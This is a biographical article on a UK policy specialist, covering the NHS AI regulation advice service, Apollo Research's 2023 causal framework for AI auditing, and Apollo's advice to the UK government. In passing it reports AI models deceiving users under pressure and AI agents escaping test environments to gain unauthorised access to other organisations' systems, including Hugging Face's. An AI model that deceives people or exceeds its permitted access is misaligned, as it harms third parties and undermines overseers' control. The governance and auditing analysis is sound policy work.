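# Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir: her work in NHS technology regulation, at Apollo Research and in UK AI policy

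## Early career and the NHS advice service on AI regulation

Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir is a policy specialist who has worked on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK, at the National Health Service (NHS) and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. At the NHS she led the delivery of an online service that explains to the makers and buyers of medical AI which rules apply to them. She was the second of eight authors of Apollo's November 2023 paper "A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing". Apollo began in 2023 and works mainly on what it calls scheming, in which an advanced AI system covertly pursues aims its makers did not intend, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. It also helps governments and international bodies write rules and standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, according to its *Reducing the risk*. In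 this field, an audit checks an AI system or the organisation building it to give assurance that the system is safe. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do.

No known profile of Ní Ghuidhir covers both her NHS work and her work at Apollo Research. Her NHS-era profiles do not mention Apollo, and the Apollo paper has no author biographies. There is decent circumstantial evidence that both careers belong to the same person, because the name is uncommon, the field is the same and the dates fit. The NHS service opened in June 2023 and the paper came out that November. A CV listing both roles would be stronger evidence.

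### From hospital management to AI policy

Ní Ghuidhir was a hospital service manager before she moved into policy, according to GIANT Health's *Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir*, a conference speaker profile from 2020. By then she was Innovation Strategy and Policy Manager at the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a group within NHS England that helps bring new products into use. A later profile from the Hamlyn Symposium, a medical robotics meeting in London, adds that she worked in mental health and acute hospital services in the UK and in supply chain operations in South Africa. Neither profile gives dates or employers for those jobs or mentions her education.

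Her national work included the NHS Test Beds programme and "real-world evaluation", which means studying how a product performs in ordinary care. She also worked on the NHS Innovation Service, a website that gives companies and inventors a single point of entry to the NHS. GIANT Health's profile credits her with leading the service's "alpha", or prototype stage, while the Hamlyn Symposium's profile credits her more broadly with leading its development.

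In 2020 she was about to move to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth using, to lead its AI policy programmes. The Hamlyn profile is undated but was probably written in late 2022 or 2023. It includes the web address of the advice service under its final name, and an early version of that site went online only in August 2022, according to NHS England's *The multi-agency advisory service (MAAS)*. The profile doesn't name her employer, but it was probably NICE. The project team took enquiries at a NICE email address, and NICE's *Multi-agency advisory service for AI and data-driven technologies* claims "a leading role" for NICE in the service.

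She also sat on panels that awarded public funding to AI technologies, and in the year before the Hamlyn profile she chaired the panels for phases 3 and 4 of the third round of the NHS AI Award. The scheme allocated more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024, according to NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations*. Phase 1 funded design and feasibility testing, phase 2 clinical validation, phase 3 a product's first live deployment, and phase 4 its use at several sites with an independent study of the results.

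The award's first two rounds, before the one she chaired, showed how hard it is to find out whether such products work. Independent evaluators studied thirteen phase 4 products from those rounds, and only two of the studies were randomised trials. NHS England attributed part of the difficulty to commissioning the evaluators after the panels had picked the winners. By then the companies had settled their deployment plans, which sometimes limited the choice of hospitals, the time for collecting data or the scope for randomising.

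### Four bodies and one website

The advice service that Ní Ghuidhir led grew out of a complaint that nobody was in charge of the whole regulatory process for British health technology. In 2019 NHSX, then the health service's technology unit, counted five regulators, four statutory bodies and many other organisations with some say over medical AI. Almost half of the developers NHSX heard from were not seeking ethical approval before they began. A similar share neither had nor planned to seek medical device certification, though many of them probably needed it.

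Four of these bodies became partners in the project, and each looks at a different side of the same product:

- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices across the UK, and software can be a medical device.
- The Health Research Authority (HRA) protects patients and the public in health research, including research that uses their data.
- NICE judges whether a technology works well enough, and cheaply enough, for the NHS to want it.
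- The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates the organisations that provide care in England, such as the hospital where the software ends up.

A company could satisfy one of them and still have the other three to deal with.

The NHS AI Lab, a programme that NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care launched in 2019, funded the advice service. Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) puts the Lab's budget at £250 million, the Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* at £170 million, and Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* at £143.5 million, even though the Usher Institute and Arden & GEM worked on the same evaluation. None of the three gives the advice service's share.

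The project, first called the multi-agency advisory service (MAAS), started with interviews. Wheeler's *What do developers and adopters of AI health technologies want?* reports on a first round with 10 developers, nine adopters (people and organisations that buy, deploy or use a technology in care) and 15 representative organisations, such as industry bodies. The interviewees wanted clear and direct advice. The team then drew up a "pathway map" of legal requirements and good practice, tested it in workshops, and went through each regulator's remit with its staff before turning the map into web pages. All this took more than two years, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Navigating the Future*, a post by Rebecca Boffa (2024).

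UKAuthority reported that by 2022 the service was in a "beta" pilot, a public trial, and had a prominent place in the AI Lab's roadmap. The partners put up the early site for developers that August and planned to add material for adopters in early 2023. According to a dated copy of NICE's announcement, the service fully launched on 12 June 2023 as the AI and Digital Regulations Service.

Many people built it, and the sources credit Ní Ghuidhir with leading the delivery of MAAS and developing the service that came out of it. They do not show which pages she wrote or which policy choices she made.

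The site has separate pathways for developers and adopters, setting out what each needs to do and when. It also has summaries of the four partners' rules, case studies, expert posts and a glossary. Labels show which parts of the UK each piece of guidance covers, because the partners' remits differ. At the launch, NICE also promised access to specialist support from the partners and answers to individual enquiries. The Health Research Authority explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Regulations Service* that bespoke advice on complex questions would come through a link to the NHS Innovation Service, which Ní Ghuidhir had worked on earlier. The AI and Digital Regulations Service is now mostly a well-organised reference site, which tells visitors that it provides no direct advisory support itself and sends them to a list of help available elsewhere.

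### The route for a chest X-ray program

If a company has written a program that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays and wants English hospitals to use it, the four partners' rules apply at different points.

The company has to start by defining the program's intended purpose, because much of the rest depends on it. Software that looks for signs of cancer has a medical purpose and counts as a medical device. It is less clear whether software that only makes clinical administration more efficient counts as one. Companies and evaluators in the AI Award disagreed over whether such products were devices, and NHS England advised bringing in regulatory expertise early.

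The next step is testing on patients' images, which needs HRA approval if the study is research but not if it is a "service evaluation" carried out as part of routine care. This distinction held up several AI Award projects. Their teams had classed the work as service evaluation, but the managers of national datasets and hospital research offices refused them data until they could show HRA approval. Written confirmation from the HRA that no approval was necessary helped to resolve the problem. The HRA has an online tool for telling the two kinds of study apart, and NHS England directs teams that are still unsure to the advice service or the HRA.

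To sell the program, the company must then meet the UK's medical device regulations of 2002, which the MHRA oversees. The program needs a UKCA mark (the British conformity mark) or its European equivalent, the CE mark, and the company must register it with the MHRA. How much outside scrutiny it gets depends on its risk class. One AI Award company planned to move its product from Class I, the lowest, to Class IIa partway through the scheme, and the evaluators had to design their study to allow for this. Two well-known problems with medical AI are poor performance on patients unlike those in the training data and bias against some groups. In a reply to its advisers on regulation, reproduced in the British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE*, the government said that the general safety requirements already cover both.

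A mark makes the program legal to sell, but a NICE recommendation can help persuade hospitals to use it. NICE's evidence standards sort digital products into tiers, based partly on how much harm a mistake could do. For AI Award products aimed at a NICE decision, NICE first did an early assessment to identify gaps in the evidence, and the evaluators designed their studies to fill them. According to the MHRA's public guide to AI devices, if NICE recommends a technology, the NHS can fund it and use it across the country.

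The hospital then decides how to use the program. It could let the program replace one of two human readers, or keep both and use the program to flag cases they missed. Both uses can fall within the same approved purpose, but they carry different risks, and a study of one may reveal little about the other. Staff also need to learn how the program tends to behave. In one AI Award study, radiologists noticed that the program had trouble with nodules next to a blood vessel. The CQC looks at the hospital and the quality of its care.

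Rules in force since June 2025 require the company to have a plan for monitoring the program once it is in use, report and investigate serious problems, fix faults, tell customers about them and review safety regularly.

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 NHS England began funding 12 networks, covering 66 NHS trusts, to introduce AI for chest diagnosis. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the plan for a later study of the same programme, still notes limited evidence on real-world use, cost-effectiveness and how patients and staff find these tools. A company can therefore follow every step on the map and the hospital may still have little evidence for judging its tool.

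### Use, limits and the position in 2026

It is hard to tell how much difference the service has made. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Harnessing user feedback* describes surveys, drop-in sessions and questionnaires to email subscribers, and quotes a delighted user, but gives no visitor numbers. An independent evaluator helped the team define the service's goals and how it might have an effect, but Boffa's post does not name the firm or give any results. The launch announcement included praise from hospital specialists, which is weak evidence of later use. One of them, Haris Shuaib of Guy's and St Thomas' in London, called bringing AI into the hospital a "challenging and risky responsibility" that the service would ease.

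The University of Edinburgh's evaluation, published in April 2025, covered the whole AI Lab. It reported promising early returns for some of the technologies the Lab had supported. It also identified barriers to wider use, namely procurement, integration with existing systems and a poor match with NHS needs, which a website about regulation can do little to address.

The most useful evidence comes from workshops that NHS England ran in London after the launch with CERSI-AI, a centre for research on regulating medical AI. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Navigating the complex world of regulation* reports that developers and clinicians still found the route slow and hard to navigate. They had enough guidance, but wanted to know where to start, how long each stage usually takes, what counts as enough evidence, when a stage is finished and whom to ring. Similar complaints had prompted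 the project. It is probably fairer to say that the service fixed the part of the problem a website can fix, by putting the rules in one place, than to say that it failed. On this reading, users still lack a person with the authority to tell them they have done enough.

The service issues no licences and approves no studies, and a manufacturer that follows its guidance remains legally responsible. Each partner keeps its own powers and timetable. If two partners ask for overlapping evidence, the site can show the overlap, but the partners would have to change their own procedures to remove it.

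In the summer of 2026 the service was still running, with a banner marking it as a beta. In the same reply to its advisers, the government cited the service as part of its answer to the call for clearer guidance. Its backers hope to make it the "front door" for AI regulation in UK health care, with interactive pathways and links to live support.

The MHRA has set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a non-statutory group that advises it on a new regulatory framework due for publication in 2026. Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye doctor who also runs CERSI-AI, chairs the Commission, so the complaints from the London workshops could reach it through him. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, wanted a high-level framework by mid-2026 but admitted that the date would be a challenge, according to Digital Health News' *Overarching AI regulation expected by mid 2026,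 says MHRA chief*. He argued that Parliament cannot rewrite detailed rules as fast as the technology changes, so the framework has to "come up a level". The Commission also draws on the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the MHRA uses real products to work through regulatory problems, as Digital Health News' *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reported.

Two changes would matter most to the X-ray company. The UK is moving towards wider acceptance of CE marks, which should speed up entry to the British market, according to the law firm Sidley's *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (2026). The MHRA has also outlined "predetermined change control plans", under which a company agrees certain future modifications with the regulator in advance and can make them without another review. The current rules were written for devices that stay the same once sold,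 so they are a poor fit for programs that improve with retraining. Developers had raised this problem with the MAAS team at the outset.

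## The causal framework for AI auditing and her part in it

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Apollo published on 8 November 2023, according to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*. The paper proposed mostly new rules, whereas the NHS service that Ní Ghuidhir led, which had opened five months earlier, explained existing ones. It covers checks on frontier AI that could help to prevent a catastrophe, and leaves aside smaller or nearer harms such as bias.

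### Who did what

The paper's contributions statement makes her part in it clearer than her part in the NHS work. Lee Sharkey, the first author, conceived the paper, drafted every section, designed the first versions of the figures and did the final edit. Ní Ghuidhir "contributed substantial editing throughout". She also discussed the conceptual parts with Dan Braun and Marius Hobbhahn, and she gave feedback and helped with the figures alongside Charlotte Stix and Mikita Balesni. The other two authors, Jérémy Scheurer and Lucius Bushnaq, gave technical comments and references.

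This large editorial role probably explains why her name comes second, but it doesn't make any particular idea hers. The statement does not record which concepts came out of the discussions, so it is safest to treat the paper's views as the joint views of eight people, with Sharkey as the main author.

Ní Ghuidhir had a smaller part in a companion post, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), published five days later. It explains how audits might make AI safer and how they might fail. Sharkey led and edited it, Hobbhahn contributed to most of it, and she was one of six colleagues who gave "feedback and discussion".

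### Working back from the effects

The framework starts with an AI system's effects on the world and works back to their causes. A system affects the world through its behaviour, meaning the outputs and actions it produces. That behaviour depends on nine determinants, some of which are in place before training begins. An auditor who waits for harmful behaviour is too late, so the framework places checks earlier in the causal chain. The table lists the audits most directly relevant to each determinant.

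| Determinant | What it covers | Main audits |
|---|---|---|
| Available affordances | Resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access | Deployment, training design, security |
| Absolute capabilities and propensities | What the system could do, and what it tends to do | System evaluations |
| Mechanistic structure | The algorithms inside the system | System evaluations |
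| Learning | Training, later fine-tuning, and picking up skills from a prompt | System evaluations |
| Effective compute and training data | Computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its use, and the content of the data | Training design |
| Security | Protection against theft, misuse and escape | Security |
| Deployment design | Who gets access, when, and to what | Deployment |
| Training-experiment design | The plan for building the system, including its safety procedures | Training design |
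| Governance and institutions | The rules, incentives and responsibilities around developers | Governance |

The paper counts evaluations as audits, although an auditor in most industries checks a company against fixed standards. It favours fixed standards too, but in 2023 the science was too young to supply many. The paper also refers to AI systems rather than AI models. A system is the trained model plus its standing prompts and any database it consults. Testing the model alone could mislead, because a model with no hacking skills may acquire some if its prompt contains the manual for a hacking tool.

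### Three kinds of capability

What a system can do depends partly on its surroundings, so Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances, including ones it can't obtain. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current position. Every contextual capability is therefore reachable, and every reachable one is absolute. A chatbot in storage that nobody has loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual or reachable one.

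A system's propensities are what it tends to do, out of all the things it can do. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, was capable of producing harmful content, and users could "jailbreak" it to get that content, but it had a propensity to refuse and usually did. Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. A single success proves that a system can do something, but to learn what it tends to do, a tester needs a representative sample of a vast number of possible situations.

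The paper uses the example of adding two six-digit numbers, which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, might not manage by itself. If it has no browser and no means of getting one, six-digit addition is neither a contextual nor a reachable capability. With a browser, it could find an online calculator, so addition becomes reachable. On a strict reading of the definitions, addition becomes contextual only when the calculator is open. The system's absolute capabilities don't change, because they already included whatever it could do with a calculator.

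The audit the browser would trigger depends on how the system gets it. A company that wants to add a browser to a product already in use would need a deployment audit. If the system will have the browser during training, the training design audit should cover it. Security audits help ensure that a system doesn't have a browser nobody meant to give it.

The same reasoning applies to capabilities that, unlike arithmetic, could be harmful. A very capable system that can interact only with researchers, through a terminal, has limited contextual capabilities, but its reachable capabilities may be dangerously large if it can persuade them to connect it to the internet.

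In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four incidents involving unintended internet access. During security tests, its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Nobody had proposed this change, so a rule about auditing proposed changes would not have caught it, though a security audit might have. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also found recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, which are problems of propensity in the 2023 paper's terms.

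### What the authors wanted

Sharkey and colleagues' main recommendation is that any proposal to expand a system's affordances should go through an audit, with a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. They think the distinction between training and deployment, which earlier frameworks relied on, matters only because deployment usually brings more affordances, and that it misses some cases. For example, a system that learns from live conversations during training affects people before its release.

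Looking at affordances also brings together decisions that people often discuss separately: releasing a system more widely, connecting it to tools, loosening its guardrails, or publishing its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy). The authors want developers to release systems in stages, with a deployment audit before each stage. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before publishing its weights, because protecting the public becomes extremely difficult once copies have spread widely.

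Other proposals go much further and would require developers to register certain training runs in advance and get approval for them. The requirement would cover highly capable systems that use a lot of effective compute, and systems with large affordances during training. Regulators, auditors and developers would each assess the risk, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision. Slightly smaller systems would need adequate audits before anyone built a larger one.

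"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" also calls for "military-grade" information security at organisations with access to advanced systems, and security-minded controls on publishing research that makes AI more capable. It cites nuclear technology as a precedent. The paper argues that evaluations have little purpose unless a finding of danger triggers an enforceable plan, such as pausing the training run. Its suggestions for further research include nationalising AI development or putting it under international control.

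### Weak points

The authors put safety ahead of cost, political viability and the limits of current technology, but believe that all their proposals "could and should be implemented in practice". It is hard to see how they could know this without looking at the costs. Apollo Research was more careful in the companion post, where it listed affordable auditing as an assumption behind its plans and expected most developers to avoid slow, expensive audits unless regulation forced them to take part.

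Later estimates suggest that cost is a serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a limited audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more, but stresses that these figures are very uncertain. A developer that changes its tools every week could hardly have an audit like this for every change. Sharkey and colleagues want audits to be proportionate to a system's capabilities and affordances, but they don't say how small a change must be to go ahead without one.

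Apollo also stood to gain from mandatory audits, which would bring it customers as an external auditor. In the companion post, it admitted that auditors may be tempted to lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation, but thought AI had so little regulation that the lobbying would probably do good for the foreseeable future. It also worried that an auditor with only a few large customers would go easy on them, and wanted regulators to choose the auditors.

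Sharkey and colleagues recommend strict controls on training runs above a certain level of effective compute, yet in the same section they call effective compute "impractical for use as a policy lever" because it is so difficult to measure. They expect regulators to track the raw amount of computing power and algorithmic progress instead. But algorithmic progress has no agreed measure, and regulators cannot tell from the amount of computing power when a particular capability will appear. The controls therefore depend on a definition that Sharkey and colleagues leave to future research.

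They also acknowledged that behavioural tests can show that an AI system has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If a system gives no instructions for making a bioweapon, for example, the tester may have asked in the wrong way. The authors hoped that interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside a neural network, might one day let an auditor confirm that the dangerous knowledge isn't there. They thought the field was at an early stage and wanted auditors to have enough access to do this research.

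Three of Ní Ghuidhir's co-authors, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Sharkey, soon returned to the subject in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which she did not co-write. "Black-box" access lets an auditor see only what goes into a model and what comes out. In its summary of the paper, Apollo Research argued that rigorous safety evaluations should also look inside the model to find out why it behaves as it does.

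How much does the extra access help? Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure it. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many queries it could make and how big it was. The answer depended on the task:

- When the job was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a bigger auditor helped more than seeing inside.
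- When the job was to catch a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access was decisive.
- When the job was to spot lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer of the network was crucial. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the auditor's training.

This supports the 2023 call for access when the concern is deception, as it is for Apollo, but it also suggests that an auditor may not need to see everything.

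The distinction between affordances and absolute capabilities is less clear than it looks, though this is an inference from the paper's definitions and not a point the paper makes. Under those definitions, new affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged, but a new prompt alters them, because the prompt is part of the system and the system can learn from it. Yet new tools usually come with prompts. A developer who adds a browser normally adds instructions for using it, as the paper notes, and the text of the pages it fetches typically goes into the prompt too. A system that reads a hacking manual online could therefore pick up the same skills as one whose developer pasted the manual into the prompt.

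So the browser in the addition example probably changes more than affordances. This only slightly weakens the paper's recommendations, which call for fresh audits after either kind of change. But an auditor who took the distinction literally might reuse last month's capability tests on the grounds that only the tools had changed. It would be safer to repeat the tests with the browser connected.

### From auditing systems to auditing companies

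The paper is a proposal from 2023, and there is little evidence of its direct influence. A preprint version, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, appeared in January 2024, labelled an "essay". *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) cites the framework in passing, with two other works, as an example of the attention going to safety audits, but this does not show that anyone had used it.

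Some later proposals would regulate the company instead of the AI system. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. One attraction is that a duty on the company still applies when a system gains a tool and nobody files a proposal. A drawback is that somebody has to decide which developers count as large, and the law might not cover a small firm with a dangerous system.

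Brundage and colleagues, who include both Ball and Ramakrishnan, make a similar case for audits. They warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. The auditor may examine the flagship product while the firm runs a riskier model internally. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and the company may protect its public product well but its model weights poorly. The auditor's findings may also go out of date when the company enables a new tool or relaxes a filter, even if the model stays the same. This last concern is very close to the 2023 argument about affordances.

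The two papers share an author, Charlotte Stix, and Matteo Pistillo of Apollo also worked on the later one. But Brundage and colleagues don't include the Apollo paper among the several earlier auditing frameworks they say they build on, so the resemblance may come from shared concerns rather than borrowing. The papers also differ in emphasis. Sharkey and colleagues proposed governance audits of developers, but gave them less than a page and took the three main tasks from other researchers.

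The newer proposal looks more workable for dealing with constant change. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things such as safety culture once or twice a year, holding extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatically monitoring settings that change all the time. Audit findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped holding.

Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence the results deserve. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors should be able to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think the top two were feasible yet. When they surveyed current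 practice in December 2025, outside assessments were voluntary and usually one-off.

Auditors still had little power in 2026. That year, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. The 2023 paper had called for mandatory reporting of safety and security incidents. California now requires frontier developers to report some incidents, but the law defines them too narrowly to include this one.

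## Apollo's advice to the UK government and her later career

Apollo Research hired Ní Ghuidhir full-time for a "small policy team" it had recently set up, along with a part-timer it did not yet name, according to its recruitment post for technical staff. The team was meant to support Apollo's technical work by "helping build an adequate AI auditing ecosystem". The post doesn't give Ní Ghuidhir's job title, though it gives one for every other employee it names.

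She probably joined in the summer of 2023. Apollo Research's *Our blog* dates the organisation's launch to 29 May, and the launch announcement did not list her among the eight starting members. The recruitment post offered jobs starting between September and November, so it most likely came out before the autumn. Apollo had planned from the start to help policymakers draft rules on auditing, and her recent work with four health bodies on explaining their rules made her a sensible choice for that.

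### The governance team

In its first-year report, Apollo Research (2024) still described its governance team as small, although the organisation had grown from seven to fifteen full-time posts in about eight months. The report does not name the team's members. They mostly worked directly with governments and developed policy recommendations. They answered formal requests for information from the US standards agency NIST, Singapore and the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and gave quick advice on narrower questions such as databases of AI incidents. Apollo also met congressional staff, the Department of Commerce and the US AI Safety Institute on a visit to Washington. The team planned to research the risks from powerful models that companies use internally next.

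Charlotte Stix, a co-author of the 2023 framework, was running the team by December 2024, when she signed Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) as Head of AI Governance. She has since become Chief Governance Officer. The sources do not show who led the policy team in 2023 or whether Ní Ghuidhir worked under Stix.

Very little of the team's work is published under a named author. Apollo Research wrote in a late 2024 job advert, *EU Policy Researcher*, that most of the team's work to date was "non-public and shared directly with key decision-makers". This probably helps explain why there is so little record of Ní Ghuidhir's time there.

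### Proposals for the Bletchley summit

In October 2023, Apollo published two papers with recommendations to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the UK government that was preparing to test the most capable AI systems. Neither paper lists an author. Ní Ghuidhir was the policy team's full-time member and may well have worked on both, but no source credits her with work on either.

The first, Apollo Research's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), came out on 4 October, four weeks before the international meeting the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. Apollo hoped governments would commit to exploring a common approach to classifying AI systems by the harm they could cause, and to settling the responsibilities of developers, evaluators and companies that build on other people's systems. It also hoped they would explore cooperating on enforcement, so that careful companies did not lose business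 to careless ones.

Apollo had already suggested some practical steps to the Taskforce in private, and the paper set them out:

- Before the summit, the Taskforce would hold two expert roundtables, one on assessing risks before training begins and the other on releasing systems in stages. It would turn the results into a brief of no more than four pages for delegates, showing where the experts agreed and where they did not.
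- At the summit, evaluators would demonstrate their tests and take questions alongside other experts. Apollo especially wanted to hear from researchers who had written about the limits of such tests.
- A panel would explain how governments could use computing power to pick out the systems that need the closest oversight.

The subjects of the two roundtables also appear in the framework that Sharkey and colleagues published a month later, and the summit paper defines "available affordances" in nearly the same words. But the framework put safety ahead of cost, whereas the summit paper listed costs as well as benefits for discussion at both roundtables. One suggested topic was the downside of putting "speed bumps" in the way of useful AI. Including costs made the summit paper easier for officials to take up, since they have to justify the cost of a rule to the people who will bear it.

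Apollo also thought the amount of computing power used in training should help decide which systems get the most thorough evaluations. But it warned that regulators who relied too heavily on this measure would miss some dangerous models, because algorithms keep improving.

The UK government did something close to Apollo's first suggestion. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gives an overview of safety practices, including some that companies already used and others that academics and civil society were still considering. It was meant to help people judge companies' safety policies. It covers some of what Apollo wanted delegates to learn, but it is not a four-page brief on what experts disagree about.

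Apollo had more success with its second suggestion, as its own demonstration was shown at the summit. Its later accounts of the event do not mention a panel on computing power. The summit held roundtables, including one on the misuse of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), but these were discussions among delegates, not the preparatory sessions Apollo had in mind.

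The international commitments came closest to what Apollo wanted on testing. The UK government reported in a statement from the summit that the participating governments planned to share evaluation results where safe, arrange staff exchanges and work towards shared testing methods, with shared standards to follow "in due course". These were plans to cooperate on research and testing, which is much easier to agree on than joint enforcement.

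### A regulator for frontier AI

The second paper, Apollo Research's *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), followed on 11 October and was much more ambitious. Three weeks later, at the summit, the government launched the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) as the Taskforce's successor. Apollo later wrote that it had published recommendations for AISI that autumn, probably meaning this paper.

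Apollo's main recommendation was that the Taskforce should eventually become a regulator. Its argument was that companies look to regulators for technical standards, but governments usually lack the expertise to write them and depend on outsiders. The Taskforce had both the experts and the backing of the state. Apollo proposed to get there in five steps:

1. The Taskforce would coordinate work on evaluations in the UK and advise other governments.
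2. It would pay outside researchers, through grants for open-ended work and contracts for well-defined questions.
3. It would give the government technical advice, and the government would have a legal duty to respond, either with a plan for following the advice or with reasons for rejecting it. Apollo's model was the Climate Change Act 2008.
4. It would review and inspect frontier AI models, starting with areas that need state backing, such as biosecurity.
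5. It would license "private actors" if the UK ever required licences.

The last step is vague because "private actors" could mean the companies that build AI, the companies that audit it, or both. If the term includes auditors, a licensing scheme would determine who could compete with Apollo.

The early steps are also in tension with the later ones. A body that coordinates research needs companies to talk to it openly, and they may be less willing to if it can later refuse them a licence. But a body with no powers can examine only what companies choose to show it. The paper does not discuss this problem, though Apollo's gradual approach might have eased it by building trust first.

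The government went roughly as far as the second step. AISI was meant to build testing capacity in the public sector and, as Apollo had recommended, it paid outside experts, including Apollo. The government did not go on to give AISI powers to inspect or license. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes press reports of a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. This would have made AISI more independent of ministers but would not in itself have given it those powers.

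In May 2026 the UK's approach was still voluntary. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an exchange in Parliament in which the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that the law already covered a number of those cases and that conversations about further policy were continuing.

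### National security

Apollo also recommended that the Taskforce concentrate on national security and on "systemic" risks, such as unexpected failures in energy or communications networks that had come to rely on AI. Apollo wanted evaluations and demonstrations covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, misinformation, psychological operations and political persuasion.

It also proposed two ways for the Taskforce to act on its findings. The first was a confidential process for screening strategically sensitive information from AI companies and halting its publication. This is a strong power for a body that would also fund research, and the paper does not discuss appeals or who would decide what counts as sensitive. The second was a set of plans for responding to incidents such as the illegal spread of a model. The Taskforce would start by working with the intelligence agencies GCHQ and the Secret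 Intelligence Service.

The government did move towards national security. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and the institute would also work on crime. Ten days later, in a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the UK could not get the economic benefits of AI without dealing with its risks.

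Apollo deserves little credit for this. A month before Apollo's paper, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had named cyber and biological threats as reasons for its work. It had also argued that a neutral third party should do the testing, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Apollo's paper praised the Taskforce for having national security experts on its advisory board. The government and Apollo agreed on a good deal before Apollo published anything, and the proposals that went further, on inspection and licensing, made the least progress.

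Incident response was still an open question in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, a letter published by the UK Parliament asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and what the incident meant for the UK's AI safety framework.

### The deception demonstration and the AISI contract

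Apollo's demonstration at Bletchley was meant to show that large language models can "strategically deceive their primary users when put under pressure". Apollo had been founded to study this risk, and its launch announcement had listed demonstrations as a way to influence policy. Apollo hoped that once people had seen a model deceive someone, AI companies would have to show that their models were safe, instead of outsiders having to prove the models dangerous.

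The demonstration was effective publicity. According to Apollo Research, organisers showed it to key decision-makers at the summit, and the BBC and Bloomberg covered it. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to it in a speech on AI and law. It was more limited as evidence, because it showed that an AI model could behave this way but not how likely it was to do so.

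AISI then contracted Apollo to jointly build evaluations of deceptive capabilities. Apollo reported the contract in May 2024 and said in December that the partnership had expanded. AISI also influenced Apollo. In the spring of 2024 Apollo was still extending its own evaluation software, but in November it announced a move to Inspect, AISI's open-source framework, and promised to contribute features to it.

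Apollo had advised the government to pay outside evaluators and then became one of them. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and few organisations were working on deception at the time. But Apollo was also working for the companies whose models AISI wanted to test. By the end of 2024 it had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting others with Amazon and Microsoft.

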